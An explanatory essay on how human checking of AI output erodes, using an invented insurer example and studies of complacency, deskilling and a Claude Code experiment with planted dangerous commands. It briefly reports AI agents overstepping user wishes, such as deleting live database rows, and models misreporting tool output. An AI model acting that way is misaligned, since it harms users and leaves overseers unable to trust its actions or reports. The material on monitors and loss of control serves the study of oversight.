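# When people stop checking AI output: unseen errors, successor models and the erosion of oversight

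## The argument and the terms it uses

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people examine an AI system's output and can reject or correct it. Companies, hospitals and public offices rely on this oversight to catch mistakes, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk uses. Researchers in psychology, safety engineering and AI have argued that oversight tends to weaken as systems get better, because people check a reliable system less. Its remaining errors then go unseen, and some enter the training of later models, which people check even less.

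An invented health insurer shows how the steps connect. Its model drafts a decision on each request for treatment, and a staff member reads the file before the insurer sends the decision. Some hospitals ask to keep a patient in rehabilitation for another week. The files rarely mention who is at home to help, so the model recommends discharge for some people who live alone and cannot yet manage the stairs. In the first months, a nurse on the review team notices this, phones the hospital and overturns the draft. But nearly all the other drafts are right and the queue is long, so the nurse opens fewer files, and after a year the team approves drafts in batches. Few of the patients appeal, so the insurer's database records most of their cases as undisputed refusals. When the company trains a new version of the model on its stored decisions, the new version learns to refuse similar requests. It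 matches the stored decisions more closely than the old model did, and the company mistakes this for accuracy, so the team trusts it more.

Much of this has a real counterpart. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, cite a 2024 survey in which 37% of large American health insurers reported using AI for prior authorization, the insurer's advance approval of a treatment. They describe a "toothless" human review, in which an AI-written summary can give the reviewer an idea of the right answer too early. They also warn that staff who cannot spot wrong outputs may make the tools worse, because the underlying models learn from the outputs users accept. The gap in the rehabilitation files is also real. Tools that judge when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on support at home, according to Stanford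 Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026).

It is less clear how often the whole sequence happens. Mello and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well insurers' tools work, and in the process that AI is replacing, human reviewers and older software also made many wrong decisions. The best-known figure comes from a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, the plaintiffs cite press reports that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim while its PxDx algorithm denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. Cigna called the suit "highly questionable" and said, according to The Hospitalist, that it uses the technology to verify coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster.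 A judge has let part of the case go ahead, and the facts remain undecided.

### The premises

Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Reliability breeds reliance. People who have watched a system get things right come to depend on it.
2. Reliance reduces checking and, with time, the ability to check.
3. Errors that nobody checks for go unseen.
4. The system's outputs feed the training of its successors, and the unseen errors go in with them.
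5. People trust the successor more than they trusted the earlier model, and understand it less.

These tendencies all have exceptions. Psychologists use two terms for what happens to the person doing the checking. Complacency is monitoring a system less because it has been reliable so far. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even when the suggestion is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, describes how a person usually starts by approving every action, later watches a stream of actions, and eventually just reads a summary afterwards. By then the person is also out of practice, an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. None of this requires bad intent. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that an organisation can complete all its safety procedures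 and still drift towards failure.

How many errors slip through depends on a few quantities. The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong, whether or not anyone notices. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches among those the reviewer looks at. If reviewers pick files without knowing which ones are wrong, then

uncaught errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − share reviewed × detection rate).

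Suppose the invented insurer's model drafts 100,000 decisions a month and gets 4% of them wrong. Staff read every file and catch 70% of the errors, so 1,200 of the 4,000 wrong decisions reach patients. A year later a better model gets only 2% wrong, but staff now read one file in ten and catch half the errors in the files they read. They catch 100 errors, and the other 1,900 wrong decisions reach patients, who are worse off even though the model's error rate has halved. Corrections have also fallen from 2,800 a month to 100, and a manager who watches that number will think the system has improved greatly.

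The same calculation can also support checking less. If the new model's error rate had been below 1.2%, patients would have done better with no review than they did with full review of the old model, and the nurses could have spent their time on difficult cases. Stanford Health Policy reports that Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the American public insurance for older people, approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023. A machine could safely approve many of those requests. Whether less checking is justified therefore depends on how fast the error rate falls compared with the amount of checking, and checking was the insurer's main way of knowing its error rate.

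If all five premises hold, the process reinforces itself. Each new model is trained on some of its predecessor's mistakes as if they were correct answers, and its reviewers check less and know less than before. If the insurer's model never trains on its own decisions, only the premises about reliance, checking and unseen errors hold. The 1,900 wrong decisions still go out every month, and the staff still lose the skill to take over when the model fails. But the damage stays roughly proportional to the model's error rate and the volume of work, and it does not carry over into the next version.

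The argument applies even if the AI deceives no one, though deception would make every step worse. A model with no hidden aims still makes mistakes, and training that rewards accepted outputs will reinforce whatever people accept, including mistakes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) separates this danger from deception. Its six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. They identified a route to harm that DeepMind's argument did not cover, in which staff hand over more safety-relevant work, understand less of it, and weaken the company's defences without any bad intent from the model.

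### Three conclusions of different strength

People draw quite different conclusions from these premises, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

The most modest conclusion is that organisations will make ordinary but harmful mistakes that leave patients without care, produce invoices for money nobody owes, or leave faults in software that a reader would have caught. This conclusion does not depend on any claim about successor models.

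A stronger conclusion is that quality worsens from one generation of models to the next. Mello told KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* (2026) that AI could make things worse "or at least replicate a bad human system", since that system supplies its training data. Replication alone would leave quality unchanged. Quality falls only if each generation adds new errors faster than developers filter them out. The extreme case is model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that researchers see when they train models repeatedly on earlier models' output.

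The argument's strongest conclusion is that people lose control over advanced AI. Loss of control includes more than the usual picture of a system that fights its operators. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts "passively ceding control", and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) holds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, outlined a gradual version in a 2019 essay. Official definitions only partly fit this version. The definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any loss of the human ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. But the causes the code lists are nearly all traits of the AI, such as deception and self-replication, and they do not include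 people ceasing to check its output.

The DeepMind reviewers explain how people could gradually lose control of a model without any struggle against it. To control a system, people have to know what state it is in and be able to step in when it goes off course. Both become harder as people understand the system less, even if the model does exactly what its developers intended. The reviewers call this drift "highly plausible" wherever strong oversight is missing. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, since they had little contact with DeepMind and reasoned from the record of other industries. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but still recommended that governments keep watching for the components that would make them possible.

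AI developers are the natural case to examine because their own models now do much of their work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. A flaw that passes from such work into a trained model may never be detected, and removing it is expensive because the company has to retrain the model.

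### How a model is trained, and where earlier output can enter

Training a language model starts with pretraining. A neural network predicts each next fragment of a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve the predictions. The network learns grammar, facts and styles of reasoning this way, along with the text's common mistakes. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on chosen examples, such as several thousand insurance files, each with the decision the company regards as correct.

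In reinforcement learning, the model receives a score, called the reward signal, for each output it produces, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A program can often compute the score for a sum or a piece of code by testing the answer. No program can do this for a letter to a patient, so developers instead collect preference data, meaning records of which of several outputs a person or a model preferred. They commonly train a second model to predict those preferences and use it to score outputs.

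An earlier model's output can enter at each of these stages. Pretraining text comes largely from the web, which now contains a lot of AI writing. Developers also deliberately add synthetic data, which is training data that a model wrote. In fine-tuning, the examples may be an earlier model's stored decisions. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* describes insurance tools that learn from historical claims outcomes. Once a model has drafted those outcomes, a later model trained on them is partly learning from the earlier one. In reinforcement learning, a model may act as the judge that supplies the preferences, or may have written the code that computes the score. A successor model is any later model trained partly on the outputs, judgements or code of an earlier one.

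Human feedback does not necessarily break the circle. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a tired overseer who approves a plan because its explanation reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour smooth explanations and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer's job harder to do well. Mitchell and colleagues infer that this loop is possible from how companies train and evaluate their systems, but they have not measured it in a deployed product.

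### Review, audit and the failures auditors look for

In human review, a person examines an output before or after its use and has the power to reject or correct it. Review before use protects the patient whose file is reviewed. An audit is a planned check of a sample of outputs, or of the process that made them, to learn how often the outputs are wrong. It usually comes too late to help the individual patient, but it provides the error rate that the insurer in the example was missing.

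A modest random sample is enough to estimate the overall error rate. If 2% of the insurer's decisions are wrong, an auditor who draws 400 at random will find about eight errors and can conclude that the true rate lies somewhere between 1% and 4%. A sample of that size would also show if the rate had jumped to 10%. But it would miss a fault that affects one decision in 2,000 about four times out of five, even though such a fault harms 50 people a month. The auditor also has to recognise the errors in the sample. One who works from the model's own summary of a file will tend to miss what the summary left out, so the measured error rate will be too low. An AI reviewer, a model that checks another model's output in place of a person or before one does, can read every file, but the two models may make correlated errors, which means they go wrong on the same cases.

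Auditors look for several kinds of failure. The most obvious is a wrong answer, such as a misread dosage, an invented citation or an incorrect sum.

Wrongly declined requests or applications are harder to find, because the people who could report them often do not know that anything went wrong. *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay by Stein that credits three AI tools as co-writers, imagines a hiring manager who reads only an AI's ranking of the applicants and so never learns that the AI overlooked someone with an unusual career. Insurance has an appeals process, but only a small fraction of patients use it. Mello and colleagues cite a finding that appeals overturned nearly 82% of the contested denials in Medicare Advantage plans. The undisputed denials in an insurer's database are therefore poor evidence of correct decisions, though the figure does not mean that 82% of all denials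 were wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. An auditor also has to sample denials separately, because where a plan approves 93% of requests, a random sample of 400 will contain only about 28 denials.

Quality drift is a gradual or sudden fall in a deployed system's quality that no one announced or intended. It can happen when conditions change and the model isn't updated, as when an insurer changes its coverage rules and the tool keeps applying the old ones. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) lists other causes in systems that keep learning after release, including feedback that amplifies errors and updates that make a model forget rare but critical cases. Auditors can detect drift only by repeating the same measurement and comparing the results.

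An audit's usefulness also depends on what it covers. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, November 2026) describes an internal review at UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. The review found minor issues in how the company develops the medical policies that guide approvals and denials, but it did not evaluate how the company applies them. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors examine staff understanding. The people responsible for a piece of AI research would explain it to an independent auditor without AI help, and if they could not, work on it would stop until they could.

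## Why people miss the errors of a system that is usually right

At the invented health insurer, the nurse went from reading every file to approving drafts in batches. In between, the nurse probably still opened every file but caught fewer of the mistakes. The insurer's records would not show this decline, because they count the files that staff opened. In the earlier formula, the share reviewed would have stayed at 100% while the detection rate fell.

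Researchers were studying why detection rates fall long before language models existed, often in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work and states that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. A reliable system's errors are harder to detect because they are rare and look much like its correct outputs. People who rely on such a system for long enough may also become less able to find errors.

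### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias can lead a person to disregard evidence in plain view. The nurse might read in the hospital's notes that a patient cannot manage stairs, see that the model recommends discharge, and assume that the model has allowed for the stairs. Psychologists call this a commission error, because the person acts on a wrong suggestion. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when the model's summary leaves out who is at home and the nurse does not think to ask. Le and Kunz's 2026 study of service work, *When humans stop thinking*, mentions several real cases, including one in which university staff failed a whole class because an AI tool had wrongly flagged the students' work as machine-written.

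Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed more readily with an AI's decision if they saw it before forming their own. Other studies in their review found that users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. A language model writes fluently whether or not it is right, so its style gives readers very little help in finding errors.

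A complacent reviewer doesn't open the hospital's notes, and so never weighs the evidence in them. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). People became complacent when they were doing several tasks at once and their manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it. Automation bias also affected experts, and it occurred in teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevented it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two tendencies overlap and that attention plays a central part in both.

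If the review is right, an employer gains little by telling reviewers to be careful or by adding a second reviewer of the same draft. Giving reviewers fewer competing tasks should help more. However, the review predates today's language models, and the machines in the experiments it covers did not write persuasive arguments for their own output.

Checking a reliable system less is often reasonable. Le and Kunz describe complacency as a conscious or half-conscious decision to give supervision a lower priority when other work is pressing. A nurse with sixty files to check, perhaps one or two of them wrong, has good reason to spend the afternoon calling patients instead. But the nurse decides how much to check from past experience with the model. If an update makes the model worse at one kind of case, the nurse has no reason to check more until somebody notices the new errors, which is less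 likely now that fewer people are checking.

### Rare errors and long sessions

Reviewers would miss some errors even if they did not trust the machine at all, because the errors are rare. People searching for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets appear less often, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described it in laboratory searches in 2005, and many later experiments have confirmed it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or less of the images contain one.

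Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens in a working clinic. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where cancers were common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the daily workload than in that session. The images were identical, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap, but a special reading session also differs from a working day in other ways.

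One explanation is that people stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked at the area around more than a third of the cancers they missed. People who search for rare targets inspect less of each image before they answer, and they may also fall into the habit of pressing the key for "nothing there". Similarly, a nurse who has found nothing wrong in the last forty files will tend to spend a little less time on the next one.

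People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which reduces the benefit of a better model but does not necessarily cancel it. Suppose that airport screeners miss 5% of weapons when 500 of 1,000 bags contain one, and 20% when only ten bags do. They miss 25 weapons in the first case and two in the second, so passengers are still safer when weapons are rare.

The low-prevalence effect has also proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only change that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers got feedback, but it also led to more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists, airport security officers and drivers among the people affected. Incentives seem to make some difference. In *Graded prioritisation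 of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all rewards were equal, although a target's frequency mattered more than its reward.

How long a reviewer has been working matters, as well as how rare the errors are. Classic experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for occasional signals, used signals that appeared briefly and vanished. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram, by contrast, stays on the screen until the radiologist decides to move on. Most review of AI output is like reading a mammogram. The draft or command stays on the screen until the reviewer clicks, and a reviewer who misses an error has usually chosen to stop reading. Watching an AI agent work in real time is closer to the classic experiments, because the relevant line may scroll past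 in a second.

All these experiments used pictures and signals. But an insurance file can be wrong because of a fact missing from it, which a reviewer can't discover by reading the file more closely. Until recently there was little direct evidence on how well people review a modern AI system's actions over a long session.

### A planted command in 1,053 coding sessions

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Most of these requests are harmless, but a wrong command can delete a database or publish a password. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared people's answers to these requests with the decisions of an AI classifier. The classifier blocks actions it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed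 outside the user's environment.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, even if the tester approved the request.

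The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. At that rate, human review lets through about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands, each logged as approved by a person. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

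Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers stopped six that the classifier had allowed. So both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. Testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, compared with nearly 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the classifier missed were therefore also harder for people to catch, and a tired human reviewer checking the commands it allowed would have added very little.

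Falling vigilance may not explain all of the drop over the session. People who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the testers who met the dangerous command late may have included more of the careless ones. This would not affect the 13.6% average.

Records of ordinary use fit the experiment. Users approve 97% of individual permission requests in Claude Code, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That post uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since nearly all the commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. But the experiment measured how many people approve a command they should have stopped.

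The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a larger piece of work, so it is hard to blame the 97% on laziness or blind trust. Plans are infrequent, written in ordinary language, and about what the user is trying to achieve. Permission requests come by the dozen, often in the middle of other work, and many contain commands that take effort to decode. People seem to judge well enough when a decision is worth their time and they can understand it.

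However, the two percentages measure different things. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the 39% is not a detection rate, and Anthropic did not plant bad plans to see who would notice. Even a good review of the plan does not cover what the agent does afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues describe research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

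Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to welcome the result, because an agent that stops less often gets more work done. The testers had none of their own code at risk. A programmer who could lose a week's work would probably read more carefully, and the research on rewards and rare targets suggests the same. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and these commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so the experiment shows how often they missed dangerous commands but not how well they could tell them from safe ones.

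Evidence from real projects, where users had something to lose, is weaker but points in the same direction. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in which the classifier decided what to approve. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

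The classifier also does worse on some real cases than on the planted commands. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Some of these actions came from sessions in which an employee refused them, so an attentive person had caught them. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for people who read every request with care, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence for replacing the review that most users actually do, but weaker evidence for replacing careful review.

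### Skills that fade and skills people never learn

Losing the skill to do a task is a bigger, longer-term problem for a reviewer than fatigue or distraction, which can be relieved by resting or putting other work aside. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, the more a system can do, the more the operator's skill and awareness of the situation decline. The operator is then least prepared when the system fails and a person has to take over. The work left to people is mostly rare, difficult cases, which demand the most skill. At the insurer, the nurse who has not assessed a rehabilitation patient from scratch for two years has to do so when the model breaks down.

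The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Some clinics now use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced such software with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

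The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations before the change and in 145 of 648 after it. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors. But they did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, so differences in the patients, the season or some other change at the clinics may have contributed. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way.

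A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before the AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure is close to the adenoma detection rate but does not require laboratory results. The less experienced doctors found such a polyp in 31.9% of examinations before the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases.

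Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during a period when they were also using the AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors were tested after it was gone. People may look less thoroughly while they are used to having help and recover once they know it won't return. If so, the Polish result reflects a habit of attention more than a lasting loss of skill. Doctors at a clinic that switches its AI off for good should then recover, but doctors whose AI fails for a day would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

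Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to depend on the AI, so removing it had little effect on them. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been reluctant to use it effectively. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate decline. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Doctors who are still learning would also normally improve over two years, which could hide a decline.

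A third study, by Okumura and colleagues (2026), found that unaided detection rates held up over the three years after a clinic introduced the software, although Pedersen and colleagues note that ordinary learning could have hidden a loss there too. Overall, one study shows a plausible short-term drop in an outcome that matters to patients, but the evidence does not show that experienced doctors permanently lose their skills within a few months or years of using AI.

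Beginners face a different risk, since they may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers a programming task that used a library (a collection of ready-made code) new to them, and let some of them, chosen at random, use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the developers who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it. They also had not finished the task significantly faster. Those who had handed the work over to the AI scored lowest.

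Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study, but it covers only one task and a small group. The comparison between people who delegated and people who used the AI in other ways is weaker, because participants chose how to use it, and those who found the task hardest may have been the most likely to delegate it. Still, the result matters for oversight because people who check AI-written code need the kind of knowledge the test measured. A company that lets its junior staff delegate everything will later have to hire senior reviewers from outside.

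### What makes people check more

Holding people responsible for their checking is an old remedy that helps to some extent. In 1996 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported on students and commercial pilots who flew simulated flights with automated aids. In both groups, those who felt accountable for how they used the aids checked them more often and made fewer errors. But conscientious people may both feel responsible and check more, so this does not show that an employer can get the same effect by telling staff they are accountable.

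Le and Kunz tried to create the feeling through instructions, in six experiments with 1,370 participants. In the first, people played employees of a marketing agency who had to approve four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two were wrong. One said the shop was open around the clock, and the other promised free shipping on every order. Some participants were told to verify the posts thoroughly, justify their decisions and submit them to a manager. The others were told that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look.

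People who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency, and people with higher scores were more likely to accept the false posts but no more or less likely to accept the correct ones. Low accountability was linked to complacency in all six experiments, including one with 160 retail workers, where years of experience did not protect them.

Working conditions also mattered. In a task about a customer's refund, low accountability had its clearest effect when the procedure was complicated and participants had other urgent work, which is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's findings on competing tasks. In a clinic scheduling experiment, complacent participants were less willing to check the AI's output if they believed they were working as part of a team, but not if they believed they were working alone. A person in a team can assume that a colleague will catch the mistake.

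In the last experiment, participants handled a warranty claim in which the AI's letter wrongly blamed the customer's power supply for a faulty television. Some learned that the company would judge them by whether they followed its review procedure, and others that it would judge them by results. Complacency made people more inclined to accept the wrong letter only in the group judged on procedure. Le and Kunz suggest that people can mistake completing the steps for checking the content.

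These effects are modest and partly indirect. In the simplest models for each experiment, felt accountability and the control variables together explained between 4% and 15% of the differences in complacency. Where participants had to accept or reject an output, Le and Kunz found no significant effect of felt accountability beyond its effect through complacency. The link between complacency and those decisions is a correlation, because researchers can't assign complacency at random. The tasks were also short scenarios in which errors were common. Half the posts in the marketing task were wrong, whereas a reviewer at the insurer would see one wrong decision in fifty.

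An employer can judge reviewers by results only if it learns what the results were. Since few of the insurer's patients appeal, a nurse who approves bad denials without checking them can end the year with the same record as a nurse who reads every file. Holding reviewers accountable can also be unfair when nobody could have caught the error. Gaube and colleagues warn that some arrangements make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, so a human only appears to be in control.

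### Whether users will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues consider an objection to their own position, that these problems may be temporary. People learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn the same about AI agents. On this view, the effects on thinking are real but modest, and a company that redesigns its work around them is preparing for a problem that will go away on its own.

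They mainly answer that the comparison does not hold, because a search engine's user only has to read pages and decide what to believe, while an agent's user has to follow a many-step plan as it unfolds to judge whether to permit an action. They add that users are increasingly reporting trouble staying attentive, and that one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because agents are changing faster than research on their users, and some improvements bring new kinds of error. In one study they cite, training that improved models' reasoning also made them more likely to invent tools or misreport a tool's output.

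The older research supports Mitchell and colleagues better than the evidence they cite in their reply. If users simply needed time to get used to automation, practice should have reduced complacency, but in Parasuraman and Manzey's review it did not. Self-reports are weak evidence of how well people perform, and a difference in brain activity during one kind of writing does not show that anyone has lost the ability to review. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial even supports the objection a little, since those doctors went back to working unaided with no measurable loss.

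How well people adapt probably depends on whether they find out about their mistakes. Someone who follows a bad search result often discovers within a minute that the page is useless, and trusts the next result a little less. The nurse who approves a faulty discharge draft may never hear about the error. Without that feedback, the nurse mainly learns over a year that approving drafts causes no trouble. Where developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training the model on them can reinforce the same errors.

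Many Claude Code users have adapted by having it ask for permission less often. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission request, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had at some point switched the requests off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests disabled.

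## Why organisations cut back on checking

While programmers save a little time by switching off Claude Code's permission requests, an organisation saves salaries when it stops reviewing its model's output. Its managers can often defend the decision with a calculation that factories used long before modern AI.

### When a check costs more than it saves

A factory that buys parts can inspect each one on arrival, or send them all to the production line without checking them and pay later for the bad ones. In *Out of the Crisis*, the American statistician W. Edwards Deming worked out which is cheaper. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that, under certain conditions, the total cost is lowest when the factory inspects either everything or nothing, so this is called the all-or-none rule.

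Let k1 be the cost of checking one item, k2 the cost of an error that nobody catches, and p the error rate. An unchecked item costs p × k2 on average, and a checked item costs k1. Checking therefore pays when

p > k1 / k2.

If the buyer cannot tell good items from bad ones in advance, the cheapest choice is to check either all of them or none, because a check that saves money on one item saves the same amount on every other item.

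Suppose each check costs the invented insurer $5 of a nurse's time and each uncaught error costs it $1,000. Checking then saves money only if the model's error rate is above 0.5%. At a 2% error rate, unchecked files lose an average of $20 each, so the nurses should read every file. At 0.2%, the average loss is $2, so reading the files costs more than it saves, and a manager who cancels the review has calculated correctly.

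Now suppose an update raises the error rate to 3% and nobody notices. The expected loss rises to $30 a file. Cancelling the review used to save $3 a file but now loses $25, so one month at the new rate cancels out more than eight months of earlier savings. A manager who knew the new rate would bring the review back immediately. But the insurer had been estimating the error rate from the nurses' corrections, which ended with the review.

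Deming's rule applies to a stable process, and factories that use it keep measuring the process to check that it is still stable. An insurer that cancels its review and measures nothing has followed only half of the rule. Reading 400 random files a month would cost it $2,000, or two cents for each of 100,000 files. The readers would expect to find about one error in those 400 files at the old error rate and twelve at the new one.

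The simple rule also assumes that a check finds every error. If reviewers catch only a share d of the errors, a check saves p × d × k2 and the threshold rises to k1 / (d × k2), so poor review makes stopping look rational at a higher error rate. For a reviewer who catches 20% of errors, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. The insurer would then stop checking the model with the 2% error rate, even though a reviewer who caught every error would save four times what the check costs. With the 13.6% detection rate in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the threshold would be about 3.7%.

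A manager who judges the model by how often the nurses correct it will also overestimate its accuracy. If the model makes errors in 2% of files and the nurses catch 20% of them, they correct only 0.4% of files. The manager then has little reason to consider improving the review instead of cancelling it.

The decision to check also depends on who pays for the errors. If a wrongly refused week of rehabilitation costs the patient $1,000 but costs the insurer only $100 in appeals and complaints, checking saves the insurer money only when the model's error rate is above 5%. The insurer could therefore minimise its own costs by not checking a model that is wrong in 4% of cases.

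### More output than people can read

AI lowers the cost of producing output much faster than the cost of having people check it. Catalini's working paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, as described by MIT Sloan, models the cost of automation as falling rapidly while the cost of human verification has levelled off. Once a model can draft a decision for a few cents, a $5 check makes up nearly all of that decision's cost, so anyone looking for savings will start with the check.

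Some organisations have money for more checking but not enough reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L the time a proper review of one output takes, and C the reviewers' available time. Beyond this limit, reviewers have to skip some outputs or skim all of them. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers once postpones the overload by only 2.6 years.

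Naito's growth rates are assumptions. The model is meant for institutions that cannot control how much work arrives, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. An insurer can more easily hire enough nurses if it wants to, because its workload grows with its number of patients.

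Some evidence from patent offices also suggests that reviewers check less thoroughly when they have less time. Naito cites research on American-style promotions that reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. After such a promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

### The rising price of vigilance

The calculations so far assume that an employer who pays for a check gets one, but often the employer cannot tell whether the check was done. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that this problem gets worse as AI gets better. They called this the human-AI contracting paradox.

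Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a worker who puts in effort e catches an error with probability q(e), so the final output is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). The employer sees whether the output was correct but not how hard the worker tried.

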